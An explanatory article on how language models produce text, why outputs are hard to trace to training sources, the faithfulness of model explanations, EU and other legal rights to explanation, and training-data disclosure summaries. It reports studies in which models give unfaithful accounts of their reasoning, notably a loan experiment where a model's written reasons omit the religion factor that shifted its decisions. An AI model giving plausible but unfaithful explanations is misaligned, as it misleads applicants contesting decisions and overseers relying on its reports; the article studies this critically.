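# Legibility of AI models: how language models reach their outputs and which data lie behind them

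## How a language model produces text, and what can be asked about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers usually come without any indication of which writings lie behind a sentence or how the program arrived at it. Legibility is how well a person can understand an account of an output, such as a list of sources or stated reasons. A legible account may still be false, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

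### Tokens, weights and prediction

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a primer for researchers outside computer science, gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Models long miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because their input was a few token numbers rather than letters. Each token number then becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model's layers adjust each vector based on the tokens around it, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether the word appears near "river" or "deposited".

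The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Given "The Space Needle was built for the 1962", a trained model should put most of its probability on "World". The model can therefore produce "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair" without storing that sentence as an item to look up. Different training texts may influence different tokens. For example, "1962" may come from pages about Seattle, and the words after it partly from pages about world's fairs in general.

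The numbers that turn a text into these probabilities are the model's weights, or parameters. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the gap in "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model's guesses are largely random. Training improves them by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

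$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gave the token that came next a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.25, it adds 1.39. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

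Language models are trained in stages, which are easiest to see in the Olmo models because the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other text. The models then train on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by more text (50 billion tokens for the 7B model) that teaches them to handle long documents. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

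Post-training data make up a very small share of a model's training data. For an earlier model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion pretraining tokens and 1.6 billion post-training tokens, so post-training accounts for about 0.03% of the total. Reinforcement learning makes sources harder to trace, because the answers it rewards are the model's own. Some of a model's habits may not come from any human-written document.

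After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the context changes. The context is the text a model is given when it answers, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents the software has fetched for it (retrieval). *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that data shape an output, as training data and as input context. Someone can still open a document from the context after the model has answered, whereas a training document remains in the model only through its effect on the weights.

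### Why training leaves no pointer to a source

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights before training and $\Delta_t$ for the change made at step $t$. The finished weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T.$$

Training adds every change to the same set of weights, and one cannot recover the individual changes from the total alone. Each change comes from a batch that mixes many documents. It also depends on what the weights were at that moment, so the same page would have changed them differently if it had come up a week earlier.

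Standard pretraining also doesn't attach source labels that could survive the mixing. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, argue that models fail to cite reliably because standard pretraining neglects attribution. To get a model to name its training documents, they had to insert an identifier into each one, stop the model from relating tokens across documents packed into the same training sequence, and then train it further on questions whose answers ended in the right identifier. This worked reasonably well on 100,000 documents of invented biographies. The result shows that a model can be trained to point to a source, but web text, where the same fact appears in thousands of places, is a much harder setting.

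A language model's weights are too small to contain most of its training documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a 2026 paper, puts the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens of Olmo's 7B model at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only to the extent that it has stored them. They found that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, seven billion parameters would hold roughly 3 gigabytes, or one bit for every 235 tokens of pretraining text. This extrapolates somewhat, since the models they tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Text also compresses well, so 23.7 terabytes overstates what there is to store, but compression would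 not close a gap of several thousand times.

Some language models do retain copies of texts they were trained on, so OpenAI's stronger claim, that its models do not store or retain copies of their training data, does not hold for language models in general. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it can be made to produce nearly the whole book verbatim. Models have little capacity to memorise each text on average, but they use that capacity unevenly. Even when a model reproduces a book, the output contains no record of which file or website supplied the text.

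### Two questions behind "where did this come from?"

A person who asks where an answer came from may be asking about data or about computation. The first question is which texts, in training or in the context, lie behind the answer. The second is what in the prompt, and which steps inside the model, led to this output rather than another. Someone with the whole Olmo corpus could list every page that mentions the Space Needle and still not know whether the date in a particular answer came from the weights or from a document in the context. Following every step of the calculation would lead back to the weights, but the weights would not show which web pages lie behind them.

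Asking the model does not obviously settle either question. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. With "The capital of France is Paris" as the document, the models answered "Paris" and then "context". With a sentence about Canada, they answered "Paris" and then "knowledge". The researchers then let a model answer with an irrelevant document, replaced it with the supporting one, and only then asked about the source. The reply stayed "knowledge" in every eligible run, even though the model could quote the new document. Further interventions showed that the reply depended on internal state left over from producing the answer. The reply was therefore at least partly about the computation, and did not track whether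 the document now in view supported the answer. The researchers do not claim that such replies are accurate in general.

Chat products that search the web add another way to confuse a source that supports a claim with one that helped produce it. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?*, a 2026 jigsaw puzzle made to teach the public about AI, includes a card warning that an answer produced by prediction and one found through a browser do not necessarily match. A page fetched afterwards may be a good source for the claim even though it had no part in producing it.

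### Match, influence and support

A text can be related to a model's output in three ways, which a single sentence can illustrate. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a system that searches a model's full training data for the exact words of its answers. In one of their examples, an Olmo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found training documents containing that exact string.

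A training text matches a model's output if it resembles that output, word for word or in meaning. Checking for a verbatim match requires only the two texts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines this check as a function that returns 1 if the passage occurs word for word in the source and 0 if not.

To say that a training document influenced an output is to claim that the document was a cause, so that the output would have been different, or less likely, if developers had left the document out. The leave-one-out effect of a document $s$ in the training data $D$ is the difference in behaviour between the model trained on $D$ and a model trained on $D \setminus s$, which is all the data except $s$. Nobody retrains a large model for each document, so researchers estimate this effect, for example with influence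 functions.

A source supports a model's output if it gives good reason to believe it, whether or not the model trained on that source. Worledge and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence is independent of the model, so the same sources would support the same sentence if another model had produced it. Automated tests usually check only whether the claim follows from the source's text, which is a weaker requirement. A satirical article can meet it without giving any reason to believe the claim.

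(Readers who go on to the research papers will meet the word "attribution" for both influence and support. Worledge and colleagues proposed "contributive" and "corroborative" attribution to keep them apart.)

A document can match an output, support it, or influence it without doing the other two. A true-or-false quiz might print the Space Needle sentence among a dozen other statements, half of them invented. The quiz matches the output exactly but gives no reason to believe it, and if thousands of other pages carry the same fact, deleting the quiz from the training data would change almost nothing. A historian would find strong support in letters where the tower's builders press their suppliers to deliver before the fair opens in April 1962. But if the letters were never scanned and the model never trained on them, they cannot have influenced the output, and they need not resemble it. Influence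 alone is the least intuitive case. A page on the Eiffel Tower and the Paris exposition of 1889 doesn't mention Seattle, yet training on it could make a model slightly more likely to continue "was built for the" with a year and a fair.

The software developer Simon Willison reported on his weblog in 2025 that an Olmo 3 model, when he asked it about himself, wrongly answered that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace highlighted documents that shared phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of an output or as evidence for it.

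Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a training passage can influence an answer without supporting it, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and ranked all 365 million passages of its training data by estimated influence on about 5,400 factual answers. When the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top-ranked passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a professor in California with the same first name. The model was presumably guessing the city from the name.

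They also compared their ranking with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, placing one in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for the influence method. They tested influence by giving the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. The influence method did better on this test, with an average rise of 2.11%, against 0.83% for BM25.

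Unlike the leave-one-out comparison, this test measures what one more reading of a passage adds to a model that has already finished training. A passage that taught the model the fact early on might add little the second time, so the result may understate the past influence of texts that state facts plainly. Chang and colleagues also found that influence and support aligned more closely as models grew and trained on more text, so the gap in their results may well be smaller in the much larger models now in use.

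### Readable, convincing, and true to the computation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 paper whose definitions are still in use, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Legibility differs from both, since a reader can understand an explanation without being convinced by it. A printout of every multiplication a model performed would be faithful but useless to a reader. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

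In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers and write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before deciding. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. In explaining the rejection, it called the applicant's ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern. In explaining the approval, it said that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed this concern. Both explanations were clear, but neither cited religion. Since the ratio was the same in both applications, it cannot account for the different decisions.

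One such pair proves little, because almost any added sentence might change the decision in a borderline case. The pattern across 2,500 applications is stronger evidence. Versions that gave the applicant a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. The effect is small, and a reader who saw only one response could not have noticed it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift of this kind, fair or unfair.

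Even a controlled change to the input gives only indirect evidence of whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its output. Researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process and compare the explanation with it, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

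## Deciding who needs to know what

People usually ask for an account of a model's output because they want to act on that output, such as by relying on a figure or appealing a refusal. The account that would help them depends on what they want to do.

### Six people and what would help them

A user who asks a chatbot for the melting point of an alloy and wants to check the answer needs a source that supports the figure. An exact match in the training data is not enough, because people copy wrong figures as readily as right ones. A list of influential training passages would probably help even less, because Chang and colleagues found that many such passages do not state the fact at all. The user can confirm the figure in a good materials handbook without knowing how the model arrived at it.

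A writer who has a model draft a paragraph may worry that it copies someone else's work. Wührl and colleagues point out that AI companies mostly leave this risk with the user. In its terms for the Copilot assistant, for example, Microsoft rejects responsibility for any copyright infringement that users commit with the assistant's output. The writer therefore needs to search for existing work that matches the paragraph, and what should count as a match varies by trade. Programmers may care more about a copied algorithm than copied characters, academics about claims, and novelists about style and the shape of a story. A search for identical strings catches only the crudest copying. Finding a page that confirms a fact in the paragraph doesn't show where the wording came from, and a list of texts that influenced the paragraph could include many that look nothing like it. Ideally the search would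 also cover texts outside the training data, since a reader who recognises a plot will not care whether the model trained on it.

An employee who acts on a model's recommendation may later have to defend the decision to a manager or a client. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. One did not want to have to tell a commander "I do not really know how this answer came out". This person would change inputs to see what changed the answer, sometimes run a separate analysis, and decline to use a tool that still made no sense. Such an employee needs to know which inputs drove the recommendation and needs evidence for the facts behind it. The model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that changed the decision, though it is tempting to use because it is ready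 to paste into a file.

Sometimes the employee needs no account of the model. If the documents in the file justify the decision, how the model reached the same view matters much less. Only about half of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they got. The interviewees all had postgraduate degrees and mostly discussed specialised systems, so that proportion may not apply to an office worker using a chatbot. They also spoke more often about what other people needed explained than about their own needs.

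Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know which facts about them counted and what would have changed the outcome. The explanation must be faithful, because the person will use it to contest the decision. An applicant who received the rejection from Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment would have spent the appeal disputing a debt ratio that had not made the difference. Citing sources would not help much, because a textbook may support the claim that heavy debt predicts default, but it cannot show that the bank refused this application for that reason.

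An author who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a record of the training data, so disclosure laws may help her more than any tracing method. To find out whether the model reproduces her sentences for other people, she needs matches between its outputs and her text. To claim a proportional share of the revenue, she would need an estimate of her book's influence, although a flat licence fee doesn't require one. Citations that support an answer can work against her if a chatbot cites a news site's summary of her research and never mentions the research itself.

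A call-centre agent whose chats trained a customer service bot is in a weaker position than the author. Nobody published those chats, so the agent cannot search the web for them, and only the employer has records of them.

### Negotiating what attribution is for

Wührl and colleagues propose a procedure for handling this variety. They divide the people and organisations involved into creators, readers or users, publishers, platforms such as Reddit, and AI companies. They treat creators and readers as primary, because they produce and consume the work, and the other groups as intermediaries. Members of every group have financial, social and intrinsic motives, and the mix affects which technology they need. For example, a writer can earn money from a blanket licence without anyone tracing outputs, but she can build a reputation through a chatbot only if its users see her name beside what she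 contributed.

These interests conflict, sometimes within one person. Some writers, for example, want payment for their own work but also use AI-generated art. Bargaining power is also uneven. Wührl and colleagues cite a count of at least 26 licensing deals between publishers or platforms and AI companies, and say that such deals have gone ahead without creators' consent.

They propose that the parties first identify who has a stake in a particular use of a model, then negotiate what attribution should achieve, and only then choose a method. That choice covers what gets attributed, what counts as a link to a source, and which sources the user sees first. Their most detailed example is an imagined creative writing assistant. The table lists the terms for that example beside the general options.

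| To be settled | Options | Creative-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Creators, users, publishers, platforms, AI companies, public-interest groups | Writers, publishers, users and the AI service |
| Intended outcome | Payment, credit, avoiding plagiarism, checking facts | Payment and credit for writers, protection from plagiarism for users |
| Unit | Claims, passages, characters, features of style | Similar tropes, story arcs and character profiles |
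| Criterion | Similarity to the output, causal influence on the model, or any use in building or running it | Any use, for a general acknowledgement and licence fee; similarity, for individual suggestions |
| Selection and ranking | Rarity, age, shared context, random draw | Alerts only for relatively rare elements |

Suppose a novelist asks this assistant for an ending, and it proposes that the postman wrote all the letters he has been delivering. The service searches for published stories with the same unusual twist. If it finds one, it shows the novelist an alert with the likely source and a link to the author's profile. That author receives a small payment when the alert appears and a larger one if the novelist uses the idea. Correcting the novelist's grammar triggers no alert or payment, because the model adds no content of its own. The author can look up which elements of her work people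 used, and the novelist could show an editor exactly what the model contributed.

Nobody can build all of this yet. Wührl and colleagues know of only one system that shows users similar passages from a model's training data, and it finds only verbatim strings. They also accept that the arrangement would make the service more expensive. Moreover, similarity does not show that the model drew on the story. If two writers had the same idea independently, Wührl and colleagues' ranking rules would favour the older text, whether or not it had affected the model. This preference is meant to stop people from earning credit by republishing others' work. Writers might accept it as a convention for sharing credit, but it would be poor evidence of whose work the model learned from.

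Different terms would suit fact-checking. Readers may prefer a short, free answer, while publishers may want a share of the revenue and a service that displays quotations, so that its summary cannot misrepresent them. The AI company has reason to side with its readers on the format. The three criteria leave a gap here because none requires a source to give good reason to believe a claim. Wührl and colleagues equate similarity with what Worledge and colleagues called corroborative attribution, but a text can resemble a claim without supporting it. Parties who care about accuracy would have to add support as a separate criterion.

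Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single attribution method can serve everyone. A novelist may agree to training only in return for payment, while an academic may let a chatbot use her papers for free but expect citations. These examples show that one method cannot meet every goal, but not how many methods are needed, because Wührl and colleagues deliberately give no figures on how common each preference is. One deal suggests that a well-organised group can settle on a single method for a single use. Under an agreement with a body representing 99% of Danish news organisations, the company ProRata answers questions from retrieved articles, and publishers control which articles it may use. It is unclear whether individual journalists would have chosen the same terms.

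### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people contesting a significant decision about them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if an organisation made the decision by solely automated means.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that would let her understand which of her data were used in the assessment and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the computation meets this duty.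 The Court added that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The requirement to describe the procedure "actually" applied is hard to meet with a language model. Suppose a lender has a model decide on loan applications and sends the model's written reasons to rejected applicants. Even if the letter is clear, the lender has not described the procedure it applied if those reasons omit a factor that affected the decision.

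Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also applies when a human makes the final decision. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which could be much less than an account of the model's computation. The right applies to most of the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes employment, education and access to essential services among the examples.

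It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so under that text the right already applies. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before then, so the right does not yet apply to anything. An applicant could reply that the legislators named the sections they were postponing and did not include Article 86.

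The reasons given in the amending law, available on EUR-Lex, slightly favour the applicant. They are mainly that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time, and a bank needs none of these to tell someone why it refused a loan. Until a court settles the point, a person facing a fully automated refusal has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR. The GDPR may also change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the European Commission's wider package of November 2025 included amendments to it.

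Drivers, couriers and others who find work through apps have more specific rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024. Platforms must tell them the main parameters of their automated decision systems and the weight given to each. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision such a system took or supported, and can discuss it with a human contact. If a platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so what a courier can enforce this month depends partly on the country. An office worker whose employer uses a language model to rate staff has no rights under this directive and must rely on the GDPR and Article 86.

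### Whether explanations meet an ethical need

A right to an explanation does people little good if nobody can produce a useful one. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, the philosopher Robbins (2025) argues that the explanations now possible never meet an ethical need. Robbins is discussing methods that estimate how much each input to a finished model contributed to a particular output. SHAP, one of the best known, gives every input a score.

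Robbins starts with outputs that someone can check independently. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. The doctor and patient then have all the control they need, and learning that the model relied on the mole's edge adds nothing of ethical value, though Robbins accepts that it might suggest a hypothesis to a cancer researcher. Robbins treats generated text similarly, since people can check its assertions or judge whether it serves their purpose.

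Hiring and lending are harder, because no test can establish that a candidate was the best one. People need to judge the grounds for the decision instead, and Robbins argues that explanations cannot supply them. Developers use machine learning to find patterns that people cannot put into words, so nobody can tell whether an explanation describes those patterns accurately. Even if a bank removes race from its data, the model may still rely on some combination of other facts that stands in for race, and no list of scores would reveal this. Robbins compares explaining a model this way to asking outsiders who have never spoken to a hiring committee to guess why it chose someone. Robbins proposes avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the grounds for a decision.

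People can test an explanation without reading the model's internal language. If a bank says that income decided a loan application, someone can change the income, run the application again and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan decisions this way. The Court of Justice suggested that something close to this test might be enough.

An explanation can also be useful without describing the model's logic. If the Austrian customer had learned that her score drew on a stranger's unpaid bills, she could have had the data corrected, even if the formula stayed obscure. And the biopsy argument assumes that checking is easy. A user with forty claims to verify before a deadline may check far more of them if each comes with a good source, even though all of them could in principle be checked without one.

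This reply does not solve the problem of proxies. Tests of this kind detect only the factors that someone thought to vary, so they can reveal an improper ground for a decision but cannot rule one out. Robbins is therefore wrong that explanations never have ethical value, but right that a bank should not treat an explanation that shows no improper ground as proof of fair treatment. If a simple rule that staff can read predicts repayment about as well as an opaque model, the bank has good reason to use the rule.

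## Recording and disclosing what a model was trained on

A developer can tell an author whether it trained a model on her book only if someone recorded what went into the training data. The finished weights contain no such list, and other evidence disappears quickly. Site owners edit pages, delete them or change the terms of use. The developer's software discards much of what it collects, removes duplicates and cuts the rest into tokens. If the web addresses are lost during this processing, nobody can reliably restore them, so the developer has to record them while gathering the data.

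### What a usable record holds

For each source, a usable record gives a name or web address, a version, a collection date and a licence. The version is easy to neglect, but it matters for sources such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web at regular intervals and publishes each copy separately. If a record lists only "Common Crawl", an illustrator who put a drawing online in 2022 cannot tell whether the developer used a copy from before or after that date. Licences are often missing. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) cites a 2024 audit that found licence omission rates above 70% across popular dataset-sharing sites.

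The record should also describe what the developer removed and by what rule. A filter that deletes every page containing certain sexual words may remove medical advice along with pornography, and no one could tell from the remaining text that the advice had been there.

Mixture weights are the shares of training that each source supplies. They can differ from the shares of stored text, because developers often repeat sources they consider good. If source $i$ contains $n_i$ tokens and the model goes through it $r_i$ times, its weight is

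$$w_i = \frac{r_i n_i}{\sum_j r_j n_j}.$$

A source repeated more often than the others makes up a larger share of the training than of the stored text. If a run of 1,000 billion tokens includes five passes through an encyclopedia of 4 billion tokens and one pass through everything else, the encyclopedia supplies 2% of the training but only about 0.4% of the stored text. The Allen Institute published the composition of its OLMo 2 training mix. About 95% of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the main pretraining mix came from one filtered collection of web pages, and most of the rest was code and academic papers.

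Some training text has no outside source to list. For synthetic data, which AI models write, the record should identify the model and the instructions it received, since that model's own training data indirectly influence the text. For examples that people write or rate, the record should include the instructions they were given, because raters told to prefer confident answers will produce a different assistant from raters told to reward admissions of doubt.

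Apache Sourcelume, a project of the Apache Software Foundation, aims to make such records machine-readable. Nierbeck and Goodyear describe two kinds of record. One covers a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. The other covers a model and lists its datasets by fixed identifiers, with token counts and shares. The developer marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Software could then follow a model's record to its datasets and calculate, for example, how much of the text has no known licence. The project has tried the dataset format on a Danish training corpus, DFM Mímir. Sourcelume does not check whether developers' claims are true, so a developer could mark a partial list as complete. But outsiders can check a precise claim at a stable address against other evidence much more easily than a vague paragraph.

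### A summary, an index or the whole corpus

A developer that has kept a good record of its training data still has to decide how much of that record to release. The easiest option is a public summary that describes the main sources in a few pages. An author can learn from it where to look for her book, but rarely whether the book is there.

With a searchable index, she could check whether the training data contain a particular sentence. OLMoTrace uses an index of the Olmo models' training data, but it looks up the words of a model's answer, not a sentence the user supplies. A hit may come from a review that quotes her book, so she would want to try several obscure sentences. A miss means little unless she knows which training stages the index covers and whether it holds the data from before or after filtering. She also has to trust the operator, because nobody can check an index for omissions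 without the data behind it.

If a developer releases the full corpus, anyone can count its languages, test its filters or search it in ways the developer never considered. The French company Pleias did this with Common Corpus, about two trillion tokens of text. Pleias could publish it because the text is out of copyright or carries a permissive licence. A developer that trained on copyrighted novels could not simply post them online, and releasing scraped web pages can expose personal details a second time. For the author of a copyrighted book, a searchable index of the full data would therefore be the most practical arrangement, because she could check whether her book was included without everyone else getting a copy. The disclosure laws now in force require only summaries of the training data.

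### What governments ask for

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which requires more detail for some kinds of data than for others.

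| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Publicly available datasets | Name and link for each one above 3% of all such data in its modality (text, image, audio or video); a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and their modality |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
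| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | The products that collected it |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Total size | One of three broad bands for each modality |

Small firms need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The summary must cover every stage of training, but not documents that a chatbot fetches when it answers. Developers can keep the exact data mixture private. The campaign group Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges for size and composition instead of the precise figures the group had proposed.

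Even if a developer followed the template, an illustrator with a small website would probably not find it on the list, which leaves out 90% of domains, though a large art-sharing platform would appear. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' requests about unlisted domains but does not require it. The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

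Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify them. Keeping records from the start helps avoid such gaps.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that developers must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the data were collected. Some of this goes beyond the EU template, which does not require developers to say whether the data include copyrighted work. But AB 2013 requires only a "high-level"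 summary and no list of domains. It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

On 25 August 2026, Japan published a non-binding code that companies may decline to follow if they publicly explain why. *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two ways the code lets people ask developers specific questions. A rights holder preparing legal action can name a web address where a work appeared and ask whether the developer trained on material from it. Someone who generates an output and then finds a similar existing work can ask a similar question. An answer about one web address is much closer to what an illustrator wants to know than a general summary is, although Brinsa points out that companies with poor data practices have a strong reason not to follow the code.

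### What companies have published

For months, the largest developers published none of the training-content summaries required by the EU rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. They scored each on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it used public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

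Enforcement seems to have increased the number of published summaries. On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Later that month, the Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

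The content of the summaries has improved less. In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version they used. In the tracker, the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta get grades between C+ and D+, while those from Pleias and Apertus get mostly As.

The evaluators could see only the published documents, so a high grade does not prove that a developer listed everything. They also skip questions that do not apply, which makes a good grade easier for a developer with little to disclose. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness with an image model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Its summary does not say whose pictures it licensed.

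### One summary, read closely

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page document from 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. The tracker gives it C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, so it is fairly typical of large developers. An illustrator or a journalist could learn the following from it:

- OpenAI trained the model on more than a billion images, including pictures from public sources, pictures from partners and synthetic images.
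- OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot. Site owners can ask it to stay away through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers.
- Crawling for this model ended around May 2026, although some other data may date from as late as 6 August.
- OpenAI used data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings.
- GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the synthetic data, along with specialised models that OpenAI does not name, some of them from other companies.
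- Professionals created examples of office work for training.

The illustrator could not learn whether her drawings were among the billion images, or even which image sites OpenAI used. Instead of listing the top 10% of domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". This does not meet the form's instructions, which call for a list of names, give "example.com" as a model and suggest a downloadable file, although OpenAI could point to the Commission's notice, which at one point refers to a summary "in a summarised narrative form". The scope of this requirement caused confusion early on, as MLex reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

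A journalist could learn more by comparing the answers with each other and with the template. OpenAI says it used publicly available datasets of images, video and audio, but it names only Common Crawl, for text. The developer must name any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data in its modality. If no image dataset passed that threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, since 33 datasets at 3% each would make up only 99%. That is possible, but a journalist would have good reason to ask the company about it.

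OpenAI also gives an odd period for its crawled data, roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The section is meant for pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it, but OpenAI did not exist until December 2015. Popular AI notes that in its Californian disclosure the company dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. Perhaps the earlier pages come from another organisation's archive, but the summary contains no explanation.

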